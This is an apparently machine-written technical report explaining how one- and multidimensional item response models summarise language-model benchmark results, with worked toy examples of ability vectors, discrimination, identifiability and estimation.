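# Summarising language-model benchmark results with a two-parameter multidimensional item response model

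## Benchmark results as a table of right and wrong answers

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. MMLU, a popular benchmark, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from marketing to elementary mathematics. When many language models take the same benchmark, their marks form a table with one row per language model, and most published comparisons reduce each row to one percentage. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, gives a fuller summary by using the marks to estimate numbers for both the test-takers and the questions together. In the two-parameter multidimensional version, each language model has several abilities, and each question has a difficulty and a set of weights that show how strongly success depends on each ability. This report starts with the single-ability versions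 because they already contain most of the ideas.

An item is one question or task that is scored on its own. The response matrix has a row for each language model and a column for each item, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Some benchmarks also award partial credit, a number between 0 and 1. Here is a response matrix for three invented language models.

| | Add two numbers | Solve an equation | Name a capital | Date a treaty | Average |
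| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Birch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Cedar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

### What the average keeps and what it loses

*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model's score in the usual way, as the mean of its marks. Where a benchmark has parts of different sizes, the mean is weighted so that every part counts equally. The average is easy to compute and explain, but it records only how many answers in a model's row are right, not which ones. Alder gets the mathematics right and Birch gets the facts right, yet both score 0.50. Six different rows of four marks have that average, as do about 10²⁹ rows of 100 marks. Cedar has the highest average of the three models, but only Birch dated the treaty correctly.

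Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) that the language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. That average gives no informed estimate of its chance of solving a particular AIME problem, even one that is obviously very easy or very hard.

Averaging down a column loses information in a similar way. The share of right answers is a rough guide to how hard an item is, but two items with the same share can differ in what success on them shows. *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, by Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, describes two items, each answered correctly by only 10% of the systems. On the first, those are the most competent systems, so success is evidence of skill. On the second, success is unrelated to overall accuracy and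 might come from luck or a faulty answer key.

Missing results make averages more misleading. If Alder had attempted only the two mathematical items and Cedar only the two factual ones, Alder's average would be 1.00 and Cedar's 0.50, although Cedar does better on the full table. In its subtitle, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) attributes the collapse of simple averaging to sparse data and gaps in item difficulty.

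### Log-odds and the Rasch model

Item response theory replaces the average with a formula for the chance that a given language model gets a given item right. A chance has to stay between 0 and 1, whereas abilities and difficulties are easier to handle if they can be any number. Log-odds connect the two scales. A chance of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 (0.8 divided by 0.2), and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the log-odds are 1.39. The logistic function goes the other way, from log-odds back to a chance:

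σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

For example, σ(−2) is 0.12, σ(0) is 0.50, σ(1.39) is 0.80 and σ(2) is 0.88. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, where increasing the log-odds hardly changes the chance.

The simplest response model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, has one number for each test-taker and one for each item. With θ for ability and b for difficulty,

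P(right) = σ(θ − b).

A language model of ability 1 has a 0.73 chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0, a 0.5 chance at difficulty 1, and a 0.27 chance at difficulty 2. These chances depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change them. The zero point is therefore a convention, and analysts usually put it at the average of the population they tested. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, read an ability of 1.2 as 1.2 standard deviations above that average. This reading is convenient, but it makes the number relative to the population tested. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, warn that the estimates may change when the set of systems or problems changes.

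### Likelihood and prior

Nobody observes an ability directly, so it has to come from the marks. The likelihood of a candidate ability is the probability that the response model gives to the observed marks if that ability were the true one. To calculate it, one multiplies the chances of the separate marks, on the assumption that they are independent once the ability is fixed. Take two items of difficulty 0 and 2, and a language model that gets the easier one right and the harder one wrong. If its ability is 1, the likelihood is 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53. For an ability of 0 it is 0.50 × 0.88, or 0.44, and for an ability of 2 it is 0.44 again. The best-fitting ability is 1. (The 0.53 is not the probability that the ability equals 1. It is a measure of fit, useful for comparing candidates.)

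Now suppose the language model gets both items right. The likelihood is 0.20 at ability 1, 0.70 at ability 3 and above 0.99 at ability 10. It keeps rising with ability, so the best-fitting ability is infinite, which is an unreasonable estimate from two items.

A prior solves this by specifying how plausible each value is before the marks are taken into account. The usual prior for ability is the standard normal curve, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, under which an ability of 0 is about 7.4 times as plausible as an ability of 2. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and taking the peak gives an estimate of exactly 1 for the language model with two right answers. For the one with a right and a wrong answer, the estimate falls from 1 to about 0.28. The prior has a strong effect here because two marks are very little evidence; with thousands of marks, the prior on ability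 usually makes little difference.

The item parameters also need priors. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, got degenerate results with a very wide prior on the item parameters (a variance of 1,000) and switched to a variance of 1 for difficulty. In about 4% of their columns every mark was the same, so those columns cannot show how well their items separate strong systems from weak ones.

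### Adding discrimination

The Rasch model is limited because it gives two language models the same ability if they take the same items and get the same number right, regardless of which ones they get right. Alder and Birch are therefore still tied in the toy table.

The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, gives each item a second number, its discrimination a:

P(right) = σ(a(θ − b))

Discrimination sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. At the point where ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and the slope there is a/4. Consider two items of difficulty 0.5 and two language models of ability 0 and 1:

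| | Sharply discriminating item (a = 4) | Weakly discriminating item (a = 0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability 1 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Ability 0 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

The sharp item separates the two language models by 76 percentage points and the weak one by 10, so a right answer to the weak item is little evidence that a model is strong. Discrimination can also be negative, which means that stronger models do worse on the item. This is usually a sign that something is wrong with it.

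The effect on the ability estimate follows from a little algebra. Write u for the mark on an item. The logarithm of the likelihood is then

θ Σ au − Σ abu − Σ log(1 + e^(a(θ − b))),

with each sum running over the items. The middle term does not involve θ, so it cannot affect which ability fits best. The last term does not involve the marks, so it is identical for all language models that took the same items. The marks therefore affect the estimate only through Σ au, a total in which each right answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination.

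Suppose the two mathematical items in the toy table each have a discrimination of 1.5 and the two factual items each have 0.5. Alder's weighted total is then 3, Birch's is 1 and Cedar's is 3.5. With all difficulties at 0 and a standard normal prior, the estimated abilities are 0.45 for Alder, −0.45 for Birch and 0.70 for Cedar, so Alder and Birch are no longer tied.

When language models have all taken the same items and the item parameters are fixed, an item's difficulty does not affect their ranking. A right answer to a hard item counts for more than a right answer to an easy one only if the hard item also discriminates more sharply. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025), which fits a 2PL to language models' results, explains that a right answer to an easy item affects the ability estimate differently from a right answer to a hard one. That is true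 of its own method, which gives different items to different language models.

The 2PL doesn't allow for lucky guesses, because the chance of success goes to zero as ability falls. A three-parameter version adds a floor to that chance, which might be 0.25 for a question with four options. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) argues for keeping the floor when the test-takers are machine-learning classifiers, because luck can't be ruled out when a classifier gets an instance right.

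Alder and Birch are good at different things, but on a single scale one must score higher or they must tie. The multidimensional item response model can represent the difference because it gives each language model a short vector of abilities and lets each item weight those abilities differently.

### From school tests to language models

Item response theory is much older than language models. Frederic Lord worked on it at the Educational Testing Service, the American organisation behind tests such as the GRE. *A Theory of Test Scores and Their Relation to the Trait Measured* (Lord, 1951) starts from the problem that people use test scores to measure examinees, but peculiarities of the items can sharply change the distribution of those scores. Lord's early curves came from the normal distribution. Allan Birnbaum worked out the logistic versions, which were easier to compute, and Hofmann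 and colleagues credit the 2PL to Lord's work of 1952 and Birnbaum's of 1968. Models with several abilities have remained less common in psychometrics. *Item Response Models in Psychometrika and Psychometric Textbooks* classifies 377 articles from 83 years of the field's main journal, of which 51% used the standard one-ability models for right-or-wrong items and 11% used multidimensional ones.

Machine-learning researchers took up the method in the 2010s. After a preliminary study that varied only the number of trees in one kind of classifier, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues fitted a three-parameter model in 2016 to 128 classifiers from 15 families. They added seven artificial classifiers, including one that was always right and one that was always wrong. In the same year Lalor and colleagues applied the method to language processing, as far as they knew for the first time. Nearly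 1,000 online workers judged each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Lalor and colleagues estimated the item parameters from these answers, discarded items that fitted badly, and then scored a computer system on the resulting scale. They found that high accuracy did not always go with a high ability score.

In later studies, each row held a machine's answers. Vania and colleagues used 18 language models, each saved at five stages of training, which gave them 90 rows of answers to items from 29 datasets. Rodriguez, Htut and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Examples in Multi-Dataset NLP Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted a multidimensional 2PL to only seven systems, one of which always gave the same answer as a baseline. They expected items from the same dataset to have similar parameters, but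 the items grouped by their correct label, such as "positive" or "negative". With so few rows, this is weak evidence about what several abilities can reveal, but it shows that the multidimensional version was in use before *tinyBenchmarks*. In that 2024 paper, Maia Polo and colleagues used it for a new purpose, estimating a large language model's score on a whole benchmark from a small part of it.

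The method is still developing. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) extends it from right-or-wrong marks to probabilities.

### Three uses for the summary

People want to use these numbers to compare language models fairly, including models that were not tested on the same items. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI evaluation should borrow from human testing. In their example, a system that solves an item of difficulty 0.6 but fails one of difficulty 0.8 probably has an ability somewhere in between, so there is little point in giving it much harder items.

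An item response model also describes the questions. Zhuang and colleagues report an inspection of sixty items from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, in which the item with the most negative discrimination had an annotation error. Hofmann and colleagues also found that many of their low-discrimination items had wrong labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) is mainly about this kind of checking.

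The last use is predicting results that nobody has observed yet. A large part of the motive is to save computing time and money, since running one language model through HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks, could take over 4,000 hours of GPU time, or more than $10,000 in fees. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) go further and hope that measured abilities will predict performance on tasks outside any benchmark. Prediction within a benchmark is the easiest of the three uses to check, because a researcher can hide some known marks, fit the response model to the rest and count how often it predicts the hidden ones correctly. Estimates of a language model's ability or an item's discrimination can't be checked this way, because the true values are unknown.

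## How abilities and question parameters give a probability of success

The two-parameter multidimensional response model gives the probability that a language model answers an item correctly as

P(correct) = σ(α·θ − β).

Each language model has an ability vector θ of d numbers, one for each ability. Each item has a discrimination vector α, also of d numbers, which set how much each ability counts on that item, and a single number β for its difficulty. The dot product α·θ is the sum of each number in α multiplied by the number in the same position in θ. Subtracting β from this sum gives the log-odds of a correct answer, which the logistic function σ converts into a probability. With two abilities, the log-odds are α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ − β.

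Maia Polo and colleagues describe β as a bias term that controls the chance of success when every ability is zero. Later work has kept the formula. For example, *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) gives the same formula for benchmarks that combine images and text. Psychometricians more often add an intercept equal to −β instead of subtracting a difficulty β, as Chen, Li and colleagues do in *Item Response Theory* (2021).

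With only one ability, the formula is the 2PL with its bracket multiplied out. Since a(θ − b) = aθ − ab, the new β equals ab. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018) makes the same conversion for a physics test. β therefore depends on both difficulty and discrimination. The sharp and weak items compared earlier both have difficulty 0.5, but their β values are 2 and 0.2. Comparing β values shows which item is harder only when the language model's abilities are all zero.

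### Two language models with the same average

Alder and Birch, the invented language models whose average scores were equal, illustrate the formula. Let the first number in θ be mathematical ability and the second be knowledge of facts, and let Alder's ability vector be (1, 0) and Birch's (0, 1). Both models take a benchmark of three items. One item depends only on mathematics, one depends only on facts, and the third depends on both because it asks how many years passed between two treaties.

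| Item | α | β | Alder's chance | Birch's chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solve an equation | (1.5, 0) | 0 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Name a capital | (0, 1.5) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Count the years between two treaties | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | | | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Alder's log-odds of success on the equation are 1.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 − 0 = 1.5, which σ converts to a probability of 0.82. On the capital they are 0 × 1 + 1.5 × 0 − 0 = 0, a probability of 0.5. On the treaties they are 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, which also gives 0.5. An ability of zero doesn't mean total ignorance, because the zero point of each scale is a convention.

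A language model's expected accuracy is the average of its chances of answering each item correctly, which here is 0.61 for both Alder and Birch. The tie depends on the mix of items. With three equations instead of one, Alder's expected accuracy would rise to 0.69 and Birch's would fall to 0.56. Results on just two items can give some evidence of a language model's profile. The chance of solving the equation but getting the capital wrong is 0.41 for Alder and 0.09 for Birch, so that result favours Alder's profile by about 4.5 to 1.

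*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that a single-ability 2PL puts all language models in the same order on every item. This is true as long as every discrimination is positive, and it means that such a 2PL could not produce the table above, where Alder leads on the equation and Birch on the capital. The paper's remedy uses distance instead of a dot product. It keeps one overall number for each language model and each item, places both as points in a shared space, and lets the distance between them affect the log-odds, so a language model does better on an item than an equally strong one placed further from it.

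### Direction, length and distance

With two abilities, the response model is easy to draw. Each language model is a point with coordinates θ, and each item is an arrow α starting at the origin. The length of the arrow, written ‖α‖, is the square root of α₁² + α₂². If t is how far a language model lies in the direction of the arrow, then α·θ = ‖α‖t, and the formula becomes

P(correct) = σ(‖α‖(t − β/‖α‖)).

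This is again a 2PL model, with ability t, discrimination ‖α‖ and difficulty β/‖α‖. An item therefore separates language models only by their position along the direction of its α, and a benchmark needs several abilities only if its items' α vectors point in different directions. *On multidimensional item response theory* (2007) proves more generally that every multidimensional response model in which the chance of success rises steadily with ability is a "trivial extension" of a one-dimensional one.

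The arrow for the treaty item points halfway between the two axes. Its length, ‖α‖, is √2, or 1.41, so β/‖α‖ is 1/1.41, or 0.71. A language model has an even chance of success at the point 0.71 units along the arrow from the origin, and everywhere on the line through that point at right angles to the arrow. On this line the two abilities add up to 1. Alder and Birch lie on it, and so does a language model at (2, −1), since more of one ability can make up for less of another. The chance is 0.27 at the origin and 0.73 at (1, 1). A negative β would put the line on the other side of the origin, and a language model at the origin would then have a better than even chance of success. With three abilities, the line becomes a plane.

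The length of the arrow also determines the steepest slope. If a language model's abilities change in the direction of a unit vector u, its probability of success P changes at the rate P(1 − P) α·u. P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5, where it equals 1/4, and α·u is largest when u points along the arrow, where it equals ‖α‖. The steepest slope is therefore ‖α‖/4, or about 0.35 for the treaty item. Improving in mathematics alone raises the probability on that item more slowly, with a slope of at most 0.25.

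Morillo-Cuadrado and Luzardo-Verde (2025), in *A Generalized Definition of Multidimensional Item Response Theory Parameters*, trace these definitions to work by Mark Reckase and Robert McKinley in 1985 and 1991, and argue that the ordinary length is misleading when abilities are correlated. In their example, an item has the same discrimination a on two abilities. Its length is √2·a. But if the two abilities are perfectly correlated in the population, they are really one ability, and the item's discrimination on it should be 2a. The proposed correction, for two abilities with a standard deviation of 1 and correlation ρ, is

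√(α₁² + α₂² + 2ρα₁α₂).

The corrected length is the standard deviation of α·θ across the population, so it measures how far the item spreads language models apart in log-odds. The correction can be substantial for language models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between two of the factors behind safety benchmarks, strictness in refusing requests and behaviour on what they call contextual harm (*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 2026). With that correlation, an item with a discrimination of 1 on each factor would have an ordinary length of 1.41 and a corrected length of 1.82.

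Reckase's definitions required every number in α to be zero or positive, on the reasoning that more ability should never reduce the chance of a right answer. Morillo-Cuadrado and Luzardo-Verde drop that requirement, and results on the safety benchmarks illustrate the reason. A language model scores well on HarmBench by refusing harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark and found that abilities on OR-Bench-Hard correlated negatively (−0.77 to −0.67) with those on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, another test of refusal. OR-Bench-Hard is at the opposite end of one factor from the other two, so a negative weight on that factor reflects the behaviour it rewards and doesn't mean its items are faulty.

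### Different numbers, same predictions

The probabilities depend on abilities and item parameters only through α·θ − β. If two sets of abilities and item parameters give the same value of α·θ − β for every language model and every item, they give the same probabilities, so no set of marks can show which is right.

The simplest such change is a shift. Add the same vector c to every ability vector, and add α·c to each item's difficulty. The two additions cancel:

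α·(θ + c) − (β + α·c) = α·θ − β.

If c adds 2 to everyone's mathematical ability, the difficulty of the equation rises from 0 to 3, that of the treaty item rises from 1 to 3, and that of the capital stays at 0. Alder's log-odds on the equation are now 1.5 × 3 − 3 = 1.5, the same as before. But the equation now appears much harder than the capital, though their difficulties were equal before. Comparisons of difficulty between items that need different abilities therefore depend on where the analyst puts the zero points.

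An analyst can also change the axes without changing the dot product αᵀθ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Let M be any invertible d × d matrix, meaning that another matrix, M⁻¹, undoes it. If every θ is replaced by Mθ and every α by (M⁻¹)ᵀα, the new dot product is αᵀM⁻¹Mθ, which equals αᵀθ because M⁻¹ undoes M. Such a matrix can rotate, reverse or stretch the axes, or slant them so that they are no longer at right angles.

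Rotating the example's axes by 45 degrees changes the coordinates (x₁, x₂) to ((x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₂ − x₁)/√2). Because (M⁻¹)ᵀ equals M for a rotation, this formula applies to both abilities and discriminations. The table also includes a stretch, which doubles every model's first ability and halves every item's first discrimination. The difficulties stay at 0, 0 and 1 throughout.

| | Original axes | Axes turned by 45° | First ability doubled |
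| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder, θ | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (2, 0) |
| Birch, θ | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
| Equation, α | (1.5, 0) | (1.06, −1.06) | (0.75, 0) |
| Capital, α | (0, 1.5) | (1.06, 1.06) | (0, 1.5) |
| Treaties, α | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (0.5, 1) |
| Length of α for treaties | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| Distance from Alder to Birch | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.24 |

Every column gives the same six probabilities. On the turned axes, for example, Alder's log-odds on the equation are 0.71 × 1.06 + (−0.71) × (−1.06), which equals 1.5 after rounding. But the choice of axes changes how we would describe Alder and Birch. On the original axes, Alder has mathematical ability and Birch has factual ability. On the turned axes, they have equal amounts of something like general ability, and opposite values on an axis for leaning towards facts over mathematics. The equation also has a negative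 discrimination on that axis, although the item itself has not changed.

A rotation preserves all lengths, distances and angles between arrows, so it does not change ‖α‖ or β/‖α‖. A stretch can change both. In the last column, the equation question has half the overall discrimination of the capital question, although the two were equal before the stretch. Lengths are therefore comparable only after the analyst has fixed the scale of each ability.

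Chen, Li and Zhang (2017), in *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Factor Analysis*, fix the location and scale of the abilities by requiring each to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the test-takers, with no correlation between abilities. They note that the numbers are still determined only up to a rotation. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025), which applies a related formula to legislators' votes, proves a similar result under its own assumptions, with reflections also possible. Ruling out these rotations and reflections requires a further constraint or a prior, such as deciding in advance which items depend on which abilities.

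### Counting the free parameters

Before any allowance for these changes, N language models have Nd abilities and J items have J(d + 1) parameters, since each item has d discriminations and one difficulty. The shift c contains d numbers and the matrix M contains d². An analyst can therefore choose d + d² = d(d + 1) numbers without altering a prediction, which leaves

Nd + J(d + 1) − d(d + 1)

free parameters. Bergner, Halpin and Vie (2023), in *Multidimensional Item Response Theory in the Style of Collaborative Filtering*, divide the d² choices in M into two groups. Making the abilities uncorrelated with unit variance uses up d(d + 1)/2, and choosing a rotation uses the remaining d(d − 1)/2. With five abilities that is 15 and 10.

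Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected answers from 65 language models to 109,564 items. Their response matrix contains about 7.1 million marks, and the formula gives these counts for it:

| Abilities (d) | Free parameters | Marks per free parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 219,191 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 328,816 | 21.7 |
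| 5 | 657,679 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 1,205,744 | 5.9 |

Nearly all of the parameters belong to items, because items far outnumber language models here. This makes the number of marks per parameter roughly N/(d + 1) for N language models and d abilities. A longer benchmark adds parameters as well as marks, so only adding language models raises this ratio much. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had complete marks for 134 language models on 5,067 items. With three abilities, that gives about 33 marks per parameter, compared with 16 for the much larger matrix of Krumdick and colleagues.

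The formula overcounts the free parameters when there are too few language models. For Alder and Birch alone it gives 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 − 6 = 7, but two language models and three items have only six log-odds. One ability is enough to reproduce them. If Alder has an ability of 1 and Birch has −1, then discriminations of 0.75, −0.75 and 0 and difficulties of −0.75, −0.75 and 0 give the same six probabilities as before, although the discrimination for the capital is negative. Two points always lie on a line, so at least a third language model, off that line, is needed to show that the items need two abilities. The theorem about legislators similarly requires the number of abilities to be smaller than both the number of test-takers and the number of items.

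The count changes if the analyst treats abilities as random draws from a population and estimates only the item parameters. Suzuki (2026), in *Singularities of Multidimensional Item Response Models*, works this out for abilities with a standard normal distribution. That distribution already fixes the zero points and the scales, and it looks the same from every direction, so among changes of axes only rotations and reflections remain free. The number of directions in which a small change of the item parameters affects the probabilities is

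J(d + 1) − d(d − 1)/2 − κ,

where d is the number of independent abilities that the items really use. Allowing for another ability that no item depends on doesn't raise the number. The last term, κ, counts any further directions in which small changes have no first-order effect.

Suzuki gives an example with one ability and three items of difficulty 0, only one of which depends on the ability. Each of the eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers then has a probability of 1/8, whatever that item's discrimination. This is because discrimination affects such data only through an item's correlation with other items, and here the items are uncorrelated. Suzuki proves that when every item depends on at most one ability, κ is the number of abilities with only one or two items. Each ability then needs at least three items of its own for κ to be zero. A large benchmark will usually meet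 this condition, but a small set of specialised questions may not.

### Matrix factorisation, factor analysis and embeddings

Replacing each chance in the example by its log-odds gives a table of numbers that can be any size:

| | Equation | Capital | Treaties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Birch | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

If the rows of Θ are the ability vectors and the rows of A are the discrimination vectors, the whole table is ΘAᵀ with each item's difficulty subtracted from its column. Writing a large table as the product of two thin ones is called matrix factorisation. Logistic matrix factorisation also passes the result through σ to predict marks of 0 and 1.

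Recommender systems use the same idea. A film service is missing most of its users' ratings, so it learns a short vector for every user and every film whose dot products predict the missing ratings. Bergner and colleagues use this connection to define a family of response models, in which the log-odds of success are a dot product plus optional intercepts for the item and the person. The Rasch model has both intercepts and no dot product, while the multidimensional 2PL has an item intercept and a dot product of d terms. Each model with d abilities is a special case of the corresponding model with d + 1.

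Because the two matrices are thin, the log-odds table has low rank, meaning that every row can be built from a few independent patterns. Chen and Li (2020), in *Determining the Number of Factors in High-dimensional Generalised Latent Factor Models*, note that the rank is normally d + 1, with one pattern for each ability and one for the difficulties. They give error bounds for the log-odds because the log-odds are identifiable and the abilities are not.

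Chen and colleagues observe that collaborative filtering, the task of recommender systems, needs only the probabilities, whereas psychometricians usually want the abilities and item parameters themselves. The indeterminacy therefore matters to someone who interprets the first number in θ as "reasoning", but someone who uses the response model to fill gaps in a response matrix can ignore the choice of axes.

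Factor analysis, an older related method that goes back to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on intelligence, explains many continuous scores by a few hidden factors. Each score is a weighted sum of the factors plus an intercept and normally distributed noise. The same approach extends to right-or-wrong marks if each attempt at an item produces a hidden score equal to α·θ − β plus noise, and the answer is right when that score is above zero. If the noise follows the logistic distribution, the chance of a right answer is exactly σ(α·θ − β). For Alder and the equation, the hidden score centres on 1.5 and exceeds zero 82% of the time. Normal noise would give the probit version, which replaces σ with the cumulative normal curve. Chen and Li treat all these models as one family that uses the same weighted sum with different distributions for the data, including a version for counts.

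In machine learning, an "embedding" is a vector that a system learns for an object so that simple operations on the vector predict something about the object. In this sense, θ is an embedding of a language model. It is estimated from the marks alone, without direct use of the language model's weights, training data or text. Two language models with different designs would have the same θ if they had the same chance of success on every item, provided the items draw on all d abilities.

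Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *EmbedLLM*, learned such vectors from the marks of 112 open language models on 36,054 questions. Unlike the standard response model, their method computes each question's vector from its wording. To predict a mark, it multiplies the language model's vector and the question's vector position by position and passes the products to a linear classifier, which amounts to a weighted dot product. They call this matrix factorisation too. They also suggest comparing language models by the distance between their vectors, expecting similar models to be close together.

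Such distances can change even when the predictions do not. Suppose a third language model, Cedar, has abilities (0.9, 1). Its nearest neighbour is Birch, 0.9 units away, and Alder is slightly further at 1.0. If every model's first ability is doubled and every question's first discrimination is halved, the predictions stay the same, but Alder becomes the nearest neighbour, at 1.0 against 1.8 for Birch. The same is true in *EmbedLLM*, where doubling one coordinate of every language model's vector and halving the classifier's weight on it leaves all predictions unchanged. Angles between ability vectors can also change without affecting predictions. Alder and Birch are at right angles in the original numbers, but at 27 degrees after the shift that adds 2 to every model's mathematical ability.

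A comparison must use the log-odds to stay the same under every change of axes. The log-odds for Alder and Birch differ by 1.5, −1.5 and 0 on the three items, which gives a root-mean-square difference of 1.22 in any column of the earlier table. This figure depends on which items are included, but readers can see which ones they are.

Items have embeddings as well. Maia Polo and colleagues represent each item by its estimated α and β together, at most 16 numbers in their experiments, and group items whose representations are close. Rotations don't affect the grouping, but stretches and shifts can, so the grouping also depends partly on how the fitting procedure sets the scales and zero points. The meaning of an item's vector varies between methods. In *JE-IRT* (2025), which places language models and questions in one space, the direction of a question's vector represents its content and the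 length represents its difficulty, whereas in the standard formula the length is the question's discrimination.

### Other ways of writing the formula

Researchers use several versions of the formula for machine-learning systems. No amount of data can determine the choice of axes in any of them, and some versions also have other parameters that data cannot determine. In the table, a and δ are single numbers, K is a vector of d numbers, and θ_g is an extra general ability.

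| Version | Log-odds | Parameters per item | Redundant parameters per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | α·θ − β | d + 1 | 0 |
| No difficulty | α·θ | d | 0 |
| Separate discrimination | a(K·θ − δ) | d + 2 | 1 |
| Vector difficulty | α·(θ − β) | 2d | d − 1 |
| General ability | a(θ_g + K·θ − δ) | d + 2 | 0 |

*Zipbench* (2026), a method for shortening benchmarks, uses the version without a difficulty and calls both vectors fingerprints. This version is the simplest form of matrix factorisation. A language model with all abilities at zero has an even chance on every item, however hard. Shifting the zero points now changes the probabilities, because there is no β to compensate. The method can still represent difficulty, but only by using one of its d coordinates. If that coordinate is −1 for every language model, the item's value in the same coordinate works exactly like β.

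Krumdick and colleagues introduce the multidimensional model with a separate discrimination parameter a, in the form a(K·θ − δ). Multiplying out the bracket gives the standard form, with aK in place of α and aδ in place of β. Doubling a while halving K and δ leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the treaty item, a = 1 with K = (1, 1) and δ = 1 gives the same probabilities as a = 2 with K = (0.5, 0.5) and δ = 0.5. A high value of a therefore indicates a sharply discriminating item only if K has a fixed length. If that length is 1, a is the overall discrimination ‖α‖, K is the direction of the arrow, and δ is the distance to the line of even chances. The treaty item then has a = 1.41, K = (0.71, 0.71) and δ = 0.71.

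A vector of difficulties is attractive because it seems to show how hard an item is on each ability separately. The study of the physics test describes the lack of these separate difficulties as a drawback of its model, which has only one difficulty per item. It also tried a different response model that would have supplied them, but the fits did not converge. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a vector, writing the log-odds as α·(θ − β). Its test-takers are 14 programs that try to tell machine-written texts from human ones, and its items are 32,000 texts.

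The bracket multiplies out to α·θ − α·β, so a text's difficulties affect the data only through the single number α·β. For the treaty item, where α is (1, 1), the difficulty vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all give α·β = 1 and identical probabilities, even though one of them makes the item hard only in mathematics and another only in facts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They keep the vector because a single number would lose the relation to separate abilities, and they interpret its components only as relative difficulties within the fitted coordinates. This defence is weak because, once a text's discriminations are known, the marks determine only one combination of its five difficulty numbers, and the prior has to supply the rest. The product α·β is safer to interpret, although it still depends on the zero points.

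Krumdick and colleagues use the version with a general ability for their main analysis, adapted from the bifactor model of 1937. In a bifactor model, every item depends on one general factor and exactly one specific factor. They keep the general factor but let each item weight all the specific abilities, as in an ordinary multidimensional model. The general ability always has a weight of 1 inside the bracket.

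This restriction is mild, because an item's discriminations, a on the general ability and aK on the others, can take any values as long as a isn't zero. So this version is the standard formula with d + 1 abilities, except that it excludes items that don't depend on the general one. Turning the axes by 45 degrees puts the example in this form without changing its predictions. Alder and Birch each have a general ability of 0.71, and their specific abilities are −0.71 and 0.71. The equation has a = 1.06 and K = −1, the capital has a = 1.06 and K = 1, and the treaty item has a = 1.41 and K = 0.

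The predictions therefore don't determine who has more general ability. If we add half of everyone's specific ability to their general ability and subtract 0.5 from K for every item, all the probabilities stay the same, but Birch leads Alder on general ability by 1.06 to 0.35. If we instead subtract half and add 0.5 to K, the probabilities still don't change, but Alder leads by the same margin. Krumdick and colleagues narrow the choice between these solutions when they fit the model, by adding a term that favours general-ability values that predict the marks well on their own.

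## How the parameters are estimated

Fitting the response model means finding abilities, discriminations and difficulties that give the observed marks a high probability. An analyst collects the response matrix, turns partial scores into 0 or 1, removes items that carry no information, and then fits the model. Afterwards the analyst can score new language models without changing the item parameters.

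### Preparing the response matrix

The marks come either from published results or from new runs. Maia Polo and colleagues downloaded results for 395 language models on about 29,000 items from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried 192 language models, once per item, and marked each answer with the judge that its benchmark prescribes. Of these models, 169 had answers on all eight benchmarks. The multidimensional analysis used 134 of them and excluded the other 35, which each lacked at least one score because a judge had failed to return it.

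The response model doesn't require complete rows, because the log-likelihood is a sum over marks and missing marks can be left out. Leaving them out is safe if the gaps are unrelated to the answers. If a judge fails to return a mark mostly when the answer is bad, the language models that give bad answers will look better than they are.

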